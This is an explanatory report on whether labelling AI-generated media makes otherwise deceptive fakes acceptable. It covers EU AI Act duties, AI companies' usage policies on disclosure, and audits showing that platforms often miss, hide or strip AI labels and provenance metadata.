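# Can disclosure make deceptive AI output acceptable when labels are ignored or removed?

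## What a disclosure condition is and what it needs to work

Generative AI systems produce images, voices and video that many people mistake for recordings. Some AI companies and some legislatures allow realistic fakes as long as someone tells the audience that the material is synthetic, satirical or fictional. This requirement, called a disclosure condition, assumes that the notice reaches the people who see the fake and that they draw the right conclusion from it.

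Suppose a satirist uses a video generator to make a photorealistic clip of a fictional town mayor admitting to taking a bribe, and posts it with the label "AI-generated". A viewer who reads and understands the label will see a joke about local politics, but one who never sees the label may believe that a real mayor has confessed to a crime.

### Deceiving, misleading and the case for a condition

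Whether the satirist has deceived anyone depends on what counts as deceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition before turning to objections. On that definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. An attempt that fools nobody does not count. The deceiver need not lie, or even speak. Packing a bag as if for a holiday can deceive a watching thief, and so can a true remark chosen for what it falsely suggests. A speaker can also deceive people who are merely listening in.

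Some philosophers think a person can deceive by accident. Many others think deception requires intent, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not. In their terms, a satirist who labels a clip in good faith misleads people who miss the label but does not deceive them, while a swindler who posts the same clip with the same label, counting on most people to scroll past it, deceives those who miss it.

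A rule about AI output can hardly depend on that difference, because the file is identical in both cases and the company whose model made it seldom knows the motive. Sorting output by its likely effect is more workable. Otherwise-deceptive output is AI-made text, images, audio or video that, without a disclosure, would mislead a typical viewer about what happened, who spoke or who made it. The mayor clip would mislead viewers about what happened and who spoke. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) describes a book that misled readers about who made it, *Hypnocracy*, which was published under the name Jianwei Xun. The Italian author Andrea Colamedici had invented Xun and mixed passages from ChatGPT and Claude into his own writing. He explained this only afterwards.

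European Union law has a similar test for deepfakes. The AI Act defines them as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, places or events (among other things) and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. On a strict reading, "existing" would exclude the mayor clip, since it imitates nobody in particular. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, report that legal scholars had not agreed on how far the definition reaches. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) read it more broadly. They require only that the person could plausibly exist, which still excludes a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Under the guidelines, the publisher's intention doesn't matter, and the publisher may not assume an average viewer. If children or people with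 little understanding of AI will foreseeably see the clip, it may be enough that it would fool them. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

A ban, the obvious alternative to a disclosure condition, would rule out a lot of worthwhile work. Film-makers de-age living actors and recreate dead ones, teachers animate medical data, and satirists put politicians in scenes that never happened. Much of this work is deliberately realistic. A disclosure condition allows it as long as it carries a notice, and leaves viewers to judge the content for themselves. Under the AI Act, publishers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

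The mayor clip may not meet the "evidently" requirement. The European Commission interprets the word strictly. It looks for signs such as irony, exaggeration or a venue people associate with comedy, and it does not apply the lighter duty to anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. A deadpan confession shot like a news clip and posted in a general feed would probably need the ordinary label.

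### What carries the disclosure, and who attaches it

A visible label is a notice that a viewer can see or hear without tools. It may be part of the content, like a caption burned into the frame, or the platform may show it next to the content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code published in June 2026, offers publishers an EU icon to use as a label.

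Provenance metadata is information stored in a file about how the file was made. The best-known form is Content Credentials, which uses a standard from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains how it works. The generator attaches a record of the file's origin and edits, called a manifest, and signs it cryptographically, so that later tampering breaks the signature. Older kinds of metadata, such as the Exif data in photographs, have no signature, and anyone can rewrite them. A manifest's signature does not keep the manifest attached to the file, however.

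An invisible watermark is embedded in the content itself. An encoder changes the pixels or sound very slightly, in a pattern that people can't perceive but a matching detector can find. The watermark can also hold an identifier that links to a stored manifest, so that software can recover the full record if the metadata is lost. Young and colleagues favour combining signed metadata with a watermark in this way.

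Signed metadata and watermarks both work much less well for text. Signed metadata needs a container such as a PDF or an Office document. Paraphrasing weakens text watermarks, and short passages give a detector little evidence. Disclosure for a fabricated statement pasted into a message therefore depends almost entirely on the words around it.

The key terms also have more than one meaning. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 legislative and policy documents, mostly American, and found that "watermarking" sometimes meant only hidden signals and sometimes meant every technique for tracking content. The meaning of "disclosure" varies too. A California statute distinguishes "manifest" disclosure, which people easily perceive, from "latent" disclosure, which is present but not manifest. Fábrega and colleagues' own definition includes signals that only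 the holder of a secret key can detect. If a rule requires "disclosure" without specifying the kind, a signal that no viewer will ever perceive could therefore satisfy it. The European Commission rules this out for publishers of deepfakes, who cannot rely on machine-readable marks and must use a label that people can perceive unaided.

The AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts the generator on the market, to build machine-readable marks into its output. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the generator professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes. These duties began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A platform that only carries the content has no duty under the Act, though the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms,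 gives the largest platforms a separate reason to label.

People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt from the deployer's duty, and the Commission's examples of exempt use include making deepfakes that circulate on social media. So if the satirist is a hobbyist, the Act requires the maker of the generator to add a hidden mark but doesn't require anyone to add a visible label.

What the viewer sees then depends on the platform. Platforms may ask the uploader to declare AI use, for example through an upload toggle or a disclosure field (*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, 2026). *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) finds that platforms with conditional rules typically ask only about realistic-looking material. A platform can also add a label itself. On TikTok, a creator may use the official label or a caption or sticker, and the platform may automatically label a file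 that arrives with Content Credentials (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025).

### From the label to the viewer's judgement

For the mayor clip to be harmless because of its label, six things have to happen in order.

1. Someone applies a label. The satirist ticks the platform's box, or the generator writes a mark into the file.
2. The label survives sharing. Someone may take a screenshot of the clip and post that, and a screenshot can leave the metadata behind, as *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out.
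3. The app displays it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.
4. The viewer notices it.
5. The viewer understands it. "AI-generated" could suggest a wholly synthetic scene, or a real recording that someone cleaned up with AI.
6. The viewer's belief and judgement change. The viewer stops thinking that a mayor confessed, and does not hold the confession against anyone.

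Metadata and watermarks can get a disclosure through the second step, but they inform nobody until software finds them and turns them into something a person can see or hear. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their test files through four verification tools to find out what marks the files carried. Someone scrolling through a feed will not do that for a clip of a mayor, so the platform has to look for the mark, recognise it and choose to show the result. If it doesn't, a file that fully complies with a marking rule can still reach every viewer without a disclosure they can see or hear.

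Where the sequence breaks makes little difference to the viewer. If a re-upload stripped the mark, the app hid the label in a menu, or the viewer overlooked it, the viewer sees a mayor confessing and has the same evidence as if the satirist had never labelled the clip. A viewer who takes "AI-generated" to mean "retouched" is in much the same position. Failure at the last step is odder, because this viewer knows the clip is synthetic but still judges it as if it were real. The lost label may still be useful to someone else. An investigator can read a watermark that no viewer saw, and the satirist can point to the original post when people complain.

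A label works fully only in viewings that pass all six steps. To find the share of viewings that do, multiply the pass rates for the six steps, where each rate is the share that pass a step among those that passed all the earlier ones. If every pass rate were 90 per cent (an invented figure), the label would work fully in 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of viewings. At 80 per cent, it would do so in about 26 per cent. The product can never exceed the lowest pass rate, so high rates at other steps cannot make up for a low one. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-made files to four platforms, the platforms labelled 61 per cent of them. Better wording on the automatic label could not have informed people who viewed the other 39 per cent.

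The sixth step also covers more than one outcome. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) measured belief in a post's claims separately from willingness to share or "like" it, since people share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as entertainment. Labels that disclosed only that an image was AI-generated lowered belief but tended to have little effect on how willing people said they were to share or like the post. A viewer can stop believing the mayor's confession and still forward it, perhaps to someone who will see no label.

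### AI-made, false and harmful

A viewer who completes all six steps learns from the words "AI-generated" how the clip was made, but not whether what it shows is false or whether it does harm.

The European Commission distinguishes authenticity (whether content really has the source or origin it appears to have) from truthfulness (whether what it represents is correct). Its examples of deepfakes include a video in which a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulates staff on the past year's results, and everything the avatar says could be true. Germani and Spitale make the same point about educational material, where an AI-made animation of medical data may be perfectly accurate. They add that people can fabricate harmful lies without AI. For example, a genuine photograph of an old flood gives false information if it is posted as if it showed this morning's flood, even though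 nothing in it is synthetic.

Neither AI origin nor falsity determines whether content is harmful. A film that de-ages an actor shows something that never happened, but it doesn't harm the audience. A synthetic voice reading out a private person's real address could put that person in danger, even though it says nothing false. The mayor clip is both AI-made and false, and whether it causes harm depends on details that no file records. There may be no victim if the town is imaginary, but if it is real, residents may suspect the actual mayor, and some may vote accordingly.

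Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. Process labels suit automation because a generator can record its involvement in the metadata. Harm labels require somebody to judge the content, since metadata cannot establish, for example, whether a bribe was paid. Young and colleagues stress that even validated provenance does not prove that content is true. It identifies who signed the record, and the viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

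"AI-generated" is a process label, meaning that it describes how something was made. A viewer who infers from it that the events shown never happened would be right about the mayor but wrong about the chief executive's avatar. The satirist could have made this inference unnecessary by writing "Satire: this mayor does not exist", but only someone who knew that the mayor did not exist could have written that label.

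## Which company rules permit AI output on condition that it is disclosed

The satirist should choose between the labels "AI-generated" and "Satire: this mayor does not exist" based partly on the usage policy of the company whose model made the clip. AI companies' usage policies set out what customers may do with their products, and a company can restrict or close the account of anyone it catches breaking its policy.

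These policies treat disclosure in four ways. Some clauses allow otherwise banned output if it is disclosed. Some require disclosure in addition to the company's other requirements. Some prohibit output that misleads people, so a label matters only if it keeps them from believing the fake. The rest ban certain output whether or not it is labeled. One policy can contain all four kinds of clause, and several clauses can apply to the same output.

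### Disclosure that lifts a ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers its Claude models and took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026. It prohibits impersonating real people or organisations, or inventing personas, to attribute content falsely, mislead audiences about its origin or pass a machine off as a human. The policy adds an exception: "This does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction."

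The exception comes at the end of the impersonation rule, so the word "this" in it most naturally refers to that rule alone. The same part of the policy also prohibits misleading information about people and events, and false medical information, with no exception for satire. Labelled satire may comply with those rules, but only if it misleads nobody. The wording of the exception also suggests that the user has to disclose that the work is parody, satire or fiction. An "AI-generated" label doesn't disclose that, since a documentary can use AI-generated images too.

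Anthropic's election rules call for a different label, "AI-generated". They prohibit content that people could wrongly attribute to real politicians, campaigns, election bodies or news organisations, such as "fabricated statements, endorsements, or synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". It is less clear whether the label makes a fabricated endorsement acceptable. The endorsement remains a banned example even with a label if "not disclosed as synthetic" applies only to "synthetic media", but not if the phrase applies to the whole list. A user could also argue that a prominently labelled endorsement doesn't "falsely appear" to come from anyone.

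Two other Anthropic clauses similarly don't apply to users who are open about using AI. One prohibits automated messages to voters or officials at scale if they conceal their artificial origin, and the other prohibits submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution.

### Disclosure as an added duty

Anthropic requires disclosure for some uses of Claude even when nobody is making a fake. In eleven areas it considers high-risk, including medicine, credit and employment, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the individual concerned must be clearly told that AI helped produce it. A clinic that tells a patient about the AI must still have the recommendation reviewed. Businesses that offer the public a Claude-based chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI.

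OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar duty for synthetic speech made with Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates a voice from a written description. Customers must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not intentionally remove OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and must hold their own end users to the same requirements. They also need a real person's express consent to reproduce that person's voice. A customer who clones an actor's voice without permission therefore breaks the terms even if every recording opens with a disclosure.

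SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, has rewritten its disclosure rule. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) required users not to mislead people about the "nature and source" of outputs and to disclose their use of AI "as applicable", which left users to decide when disclosure applied. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, drops "as applicable" and prohibits "misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI". A user could therefore break the new rule by not being transparent about using AI, even if nobody was misled.

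The newer text is stricter in form but vaguer about what users must do. It no longer contains the word "disclose", and its examples are phishing, fake accounts and services presented under the wrong company's name, which bear little resemblance to an unlabelled video. The clause also appears in a list of ways of "not complying with laws or regulations", so a user could argue that it covers only failures of transparency that are already illegal.

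### Tests of the effect on the audience

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, do not mention parody, satire or disclosure. They prohibit using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A label helps under this clause only as far as it prevents confusion. A notice too small to read would not help the user comply, and an obvious cartoon might need no notice.

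The word "could" sets a low threshold, because a risk of confusion is enough. But OpenAI doesn't specify whose confusion counts. Followers of a comedy account may all get the joke, while strangers who are forwarded a copy do not. A satirist working under Anthropic's exception at least knows what to write on the clip, whereas OpenAI's clause requires predicting how people will react to it, possibly including people the satirist never meant to reach.

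The likeness clause doesn't apply if an actor agrees to appear in a fake interview, even one that fools everyone. OpenAI's separate ban on "deceit" might still apply.

Other companies' clauses depend more on the user's purpose. SpaceXSI prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person". Anthropic prohibits creating fake personas, media outlets or organisations to mislead people about who is behind a message or how many people hold a view. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company gathered these rules into one section after it found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

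An AI label would do little to correct deception about who is behind a message. Suppose one lobbying firm runs twenty local news sites and marks every article "AI-generated". Readers would know that AI wrote the articles but would still think that twenty separate newsrooms agreed. Anthropic prohibits hiding the common source and concealing who paid for the message, and neither fact appears on an AI label. Anthropic also prohibits planting such sites to influence the answers that search engines and AI systems give.

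The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes how Google enforces its rules. Its examples of misuse include violating someone's privacy by using their image without consent, and using generated content for "frauds, scams or other deceptive actions". The first depends on consent, and the second on what the user does with the output.

### Flat bans

OpenAI prohibits using its services for political campaigning. Its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. Users may use a model to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to create campaign emails, robocalls or posts, or to choose which voters should get which message. OpenAI also prohibits fake endorsements, fake voter letters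 and "deceptive synthetic media". The ban covers everyone, not only official campaigns. OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

OpenAI's rules prohibit a robocall that opens with "I am an AI calling on behalf of the Smith campaign", even though the call discloses its origin. Anthropic's clause on automated messages doesn't prohibit it, because the call conceals nothing about its origin, although another clause, such as the one on spam, might still apply. Anthropic has also become more permissive about campaigns in general. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that its November policy ended a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

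OpenAI's rules are less clear about whether they ban all "impersonation" or only the deceptive kind. They list the word alongside deceit, fraud, scams and spam, with no exception for comedy. Read literally, the ban covers even a clearly labelled impression of a president. But the sentence introducing the list is about manipulating and deceiving people, which suggests that OpenAI means only deceptive impersonation.

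OpenAI's service terms are less ambiguous about pictures. Users may not use the company's image and video capabilities to reproduce anyone's likeness without express consent. A caricature made from a politician's photograph could therefore pass the usage policies, because nobody would take it for real, and still breach the service terms. (The terms introduce these capabilities as the models' ability to accept images and videos as input, so the rule fits an uploaded photograph better than a written prompt.)

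Some outright bans cover output that can do harm even when nobody believes it. SpaceXSI prohibits digitally undressing real people, and Anthropic prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery. Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors expressly includes fictional settings. Labels don't remedy these harms, because the person depicted is harmed even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

### The mayor clip under each policy

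Suppose the satirist used each company's products for some part of the clip, even if only to write the mayor's lines, and posted it labeled "AI-generated". The town and its mayor are still imaginary.

Under Anthropic's policy, the fictional mayor may count as a fake persona, so the satirist may need the exception for clearly disclosed satire. The label "AI-generated" might not be enough, and adding "Satire" would be safer. The election clause on false attribution doesn't apply, because it covers only real candidates, officials and organisations. If the mayor were real, that clause would require a label saying that the clip is synthetic, and the impersonation rule would still call for one saying that it is satire.

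OpenAI's likeness clause doesn't cover an imaginary mayor. Its ban on deceit still applies, but a labelled joke is not a clear case of deceit. If the satirist made the voice with Prompt-to-Voice, they would have to disclose that the speech is AI-generated, which the label arguably does. If the mayor were real and had not consented, a photorealistic confession could confuse anyone who missed the label, and the service terms would prohibit reproducing the mayor's likeness however prominent the label was. If the mayor were running for re-election, the clip might also count as implied advocacy, though a single video is hardly campaign messaging at scale.

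Both versions seem to satisfy SpaceXSI's transparency rule. When the mayor is real, the label is also some evidence that the impersonation isn't deceptive. But SpaceXSI separately prohibits depicting a person "in a defamatory manner" or in a false light, and a fabricated confession to bribery could easily do that. Those are legal terms, and in law it matters how the audience is likely to understand the depiction, so the label might help indirectly.

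Google's examples are consistent with OpenAI's rules. Using a real mayor's image without consent would be a privacy problem even if it were labeled. With the imaginary mayor, the only concern is deceptive use.

Clearly labelled AI output about the imaginary mayor is therefore fairly likely to be allowed under all four companies' rules. If the mayor is real, only Anthropic's wording clearly permits otherwise banned output when it is labelled, and Anthropic's other rules on misleading political information would still apply.

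### What the model can know

Usage policies bind customers, but OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how the model itself should behave. The latest version, dated 29 October 2026, has five values, two of which bear on fakes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the value of honesty and transparency as requiring a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. This value concerns the model's own claims, so a model can be honest with a satirist while writing a false confession for a character. The effect on later viewers fits better under minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and these could well include a lost label.

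The model has little information about how likely that is. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that when developers build their own applications on the model, it cannot detect whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. A model that writes the mayor's confession could put the word "satire" in the script but couldn't check that the word appeared in the video.

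The 2025 version also commits OpenAI to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found these red lines unchanged. A single labelled joke would hardly cross them. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A request for a realistic but labelled fake of a real official is arguably one such case.

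There is also little public evidence of how well the models follow the spec when they make pictures. OpenAI's published compliance tests cover only text. Its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall on those tests.

### What the clauses leave open

To comply, a satirist needs to know who must disclose, to whom, how prominently and for how long. The clauses that mention disclosure or transparency specify only some of this.

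| Clause | Who must disclose | To whom | How prominently | When, or for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: satire exception | Unspecified | Unspecified | "Clearly" | Unspecified |
| Anthropic: synthetic election media | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Anthropic: public chatbots | The chatbot or agent | The people using it | Unspecified | At least at the start of each session, or in the interface |
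| Anthropic: high-risk advice | The customer | The person who gets the advice or decision | "Clearly" | Unspecified |
| OpenAI: Prompt-to-Voice | The customer and its end users | Unspecified | "Clearly" | Unspecified |
| SpaceXSI: transparency about AI | The user | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

The rules for chatbots and advice are the most specific, probably because they are the easiest to write precisely. A business that runs a chatbot controls the screen where its customers read the notice. The clauses for content such as satirical videos are vague, and a satirist has very little control over a video after first posting it.

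A rule that AI output be "clearly" disclosed could require a caption burned into every frame, or just a line in the post's description, which most viewers never open. It is also unclear who should disclose when one person writes the script, another generates the video and a third posts it.

Anthropic's exception is equally unclear about timing, because it sets no deadline for disclosure. Colamedici, who wrote *Hypnocracy* partly with Claude, revealed only after publication that he had invented its supposed author. Under Anthropic's current wording, he could argue that he disclosed the fiction, but a reader who bought the book before then could argue that it wasn't "clearly disclosed" at the time.

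A company can mark AI output itself instead of relying on the user to disclose it. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI said in March 2026 that every video from its Sora generator carried visible and invisible provenance signals, along with C2PA metadata. Labeling a video when it is generated doesn't settle who has to keep the label on it afterward.

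Two of the companies prohibit removing marks. OpenAI prohibits intentionally removing its own indicators from Prompt-to-Voice speech, and SpaceXSI prohibits removing embedded provenance metadata and watermarks. Neither rule clearly protects a caption typed by the satirist, although viewers are more likely to read a caption than a file's metadata.

Both rules also bind only people who have accepted the company's terms and, in OpenAI's case, end users, to whom its customers must pass on the duty. A stranger who crops the caption off the mayor clip and reposts it may never have used either company's products. None of the clauses specifies whether the satirist is then responsible for the unlabelled copy. Under Anthropic's exception, the satirist can point to the original post, where the disclosure was clear. Under OpenAI's likeness clause, if the mayor is real, the company could reply that a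 realistic clip with an easily cropped caption "could confuse authenticity" from the start. In either case, the company's main sanction is against the satirist's account, which would not restore the caption to the copy.

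## How labels are lost before anyone sees the content

The mayor clip can reach a stranger's feed without a label for several reasons. The satirist may never add one. The platform may overlook the marks in the file or delete them while processing the upload. Someone may later remove them on purpose. Researchers have measured omission and platform failure fairly well, but deliberate removal is much harder to count because a fake with no marks is difficult to recognise as a fake.

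### Publishers who leave the label off

Professional publishers often don't disclose their use of AI, as the 2026 US midterm elections showed. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them. More than 70 per cent of the videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that 27 per cent had a disclaimer. Spending had reached $187 million by the election, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

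The share of ads with a disclaimer had been higher earlier in the year. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported disclaimers on 48 per cent of 33 ads. In September, the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reported them on 31 per cent of 164. If the October list includes all the September ads, only about nine of its 56 new ads disclosed their use of AI.

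Some of that fall may come from a change in how the researchers searched. In May they relied mainly on news reports, searches for ads with an AI disclaimer, and spotting obvious deepfakes. By September their own coders were also flagging ads that looked AI-made. This can catch unlabelled ads that a search for disclaimers would miss, so the later counts would include more of them even if campaigns were labelling ads as often as before.

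The true disclosure rate is probably below 27 per cent, because labelled ads are easy to find by searching for disclaimers, whereas an unlabelled ad is counted only if somebody recognises the AI in it. But the figure also covers ads that only used AI in place of stock footage, where a missing label hardly matters. The count doesn't separate these from ads that showed an opponent saying things they never said, so it can't be used to work out how often ads that would deceive viewers without a label ran without one.

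Unlabelled ads also made up 69 per cent of the ads in September but 78 per cent of the spending, so the average unlabelled ad had about 1.6 times the budget of the average labelled one. Spending is only a rough guide to how many voters saw an ad, but the difference suggests that counting ads understates the problem.

Many of these omissions may have been lawful, since only 30 states require any AI disclaimer in political ads. But Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported for the Associated Press that state laws had not stopped undisclosed ads. Some sponsors who did disclose made little effort to do it well. Reuters (2026) described an ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm in which a computer-altered James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, recites social media posts he wrote years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appear in the lower right-hand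 corner in type that is easy to miss. Under the Wesleyan method, that ad would presumably count as disclosed.

Commercial advertisers may do even worse. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 as containing AI media. Only two of those files disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company has an interest in the result, and its detector will have made some mistakes. But even if nine in ten of the flagged files were false alarms, more than 99 per cent of the rest would still have gone undisclosed.

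Ordinary users have had weaker obligations than advertisers. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked the platforms' rules in August 2026, Instagram required creators to label photorealistic video and realistic audio but not still images, and X did not require creators to label anything. Instagram has since moved to make creators more responsible for labeling both images and videos, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. If a creator ignores the rule, the platform still has to catch the omission.

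### How much the platforms catch

The most detailed evidence on that comes from an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen. At the end of August 2026, they opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and collected the posts each platform recommended for 20 search terms. Fifteen terms were about subjects where fakes could do public harm, such as "war", "police" and "politician", and five were about AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After they removed duplicates and old posts, 10,722 posts remained.

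Three of the researchers then examined a random 500 of these posts by hand, 400 from the risk terms and 100 from the AI terms. They judged that 177 were wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and that 75 were deepfakes under the European Commission's reading of the law. Of the 43 deepfakes that came from the risk terms, only 14 (33 per cent) carried one of the platform's AI labels. Among the sampled deepfakes with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views and the mean was 8 million, so a few had reached very large audiences.

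If the 43 deepfakes are treated as a random sample, the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent, because the sample is so small. The researchers say their figures are not platform-wide rates and warn against ranking the platforms by them, because the platforms host and recommend different content and provide different information about their labels. The posts were also difficult to judge, with pairs of coders agreeing on whether a post was a deepfake about 84 per cent of the time and settling the other cases by discussion.

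The coders called a post AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they will have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI carried a platform label. Unless those labels were mistakes, they gave ordinary viewers information that the trained coders could not get by looking closely, which is a point in favour of labelling.

Marks inside the picture added little disclosure. Of the 141 posts that the coders identified as AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 31 had a visible mark such as a generator's logo or overlaid text, and 14 of these had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner. Most of the 31 also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. Among the deepfakes from the risk terms, the creator's caption mentioned AI in only one case.

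A platform could make up for missing labels by taking fakes down. Platforms report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* examines the 153 million reports tagged "synthetic media" up to April 2026. About 130 million of them record removals and only 1.4 million record labels. The paper cautions that these are counts of reports, not of posts, that the tag doesn't prove a platform acted because the content was synthetic, and that platforms may add many labels without reporting them. Removal did not make up for missing labels in the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues annotated. When they checked again two to four weeks later, the platforms or the creators had deleted only four of the deepfakes, two of which had been labelled.

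### Marks that platforms overlook or delete

A low labelling rate in the feed could mean that creators had already removed the marks or that the platforms had failed to read them. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran an experiment on 21 September to find out what platforms do with unaltered files. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks that free tools could detect. The researchers uploaded the files from an empty account with standard settings, waited 24 hours, and recorded whether the platform had labelled them.

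The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, and YouTube, which could take only the videos, 5 of 8. All four labelled everything made with Google's Gemini. TikTok says it reads Content Credentials, the signed metadata, but it did not label either of the OpenAI files, although both carried them. YouTube says the same but did not label the OpenAI video. The experiment used a single account over a short period, which may have affected the results, and one more or one fewer labelled video would change YouTube's rate by more than 12 percentage points.

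Much of this loss happens because generators and platforms use different metadata formats. After an earlier audit, IPTC, the standards body for news-industry metadata, worked out why platforms recognised images from some AI tools and not others. In March 2026, Meta's image generator recorded AI origin in an older metadata field, while OpenAI and Google recorded it in a Content Credentials manifest. Instagram apparently checked only the older field and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest checked both, but OpenAI and Google used different versions of the manifest standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Correctly marked output could therefore go unlabelled, depending on where the user posted it. IPTC recommended that generators write both formats.

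A platform can also read a file's metadata, show a label, and then discard the metadata when it converts the file for its own use. The label stays on that post, but a downloaded copy has no metadata for the next platform to read. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the copies they could and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks. The exceptions were the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools detect. Google's tool looks for an invisible watermark called SynthID, so a signal in the pixels can apparently survive processing that deletes metadata.

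TikTok was the only one of the four platforms that consistently wrote its own AI labels into downloaded files. If the satirist posts the mayor clip on TikTok and a fan saves it and uploads it to Instagram, the file contains a label that Instagram can read. If the fan instead saves the clip from Instagram and uploads it to TikTok, the file may contain no metadata. Whether the clip is labeled then depends on whether TikTok checks for an invisible watermark or detects the AI some other way.

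Some of the labels that platforms apply are visible only after a click. Across the full set of posts, every AI label on TikTok and X was visible without a click, compared with 82 per cent on YouTube and 60 per cent on Instagram. If that 60 per cent also held for the test uploads, Instagram's apparently excellent labelling rate of 82 per cent would fall to about 49 per cent when counting only directly visible labels (0.82 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49).

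### What has improved since 2025

Platforms did far worse a year earlier. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) described a test with one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The file carried Content Credentials that identified it as AI-made. All eight platforms stripped them, and only YouTube disclosed anything. Viewers had to click on the description to see its notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

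Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test in the same month. It published 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

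Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made using tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Results varied with the generator, the platform and even the device the tester uploaded from.

Those results are awkward to compare with the September experiment because Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools. But readers can use their table of results to pick out the files from the three companies that Indicator had tested.

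| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026: all files | September 2026: only Google, Meta and OpenAI files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 | 5 of 5 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 | 3 of 5 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 | 1 of 2 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 | 4 of 5 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

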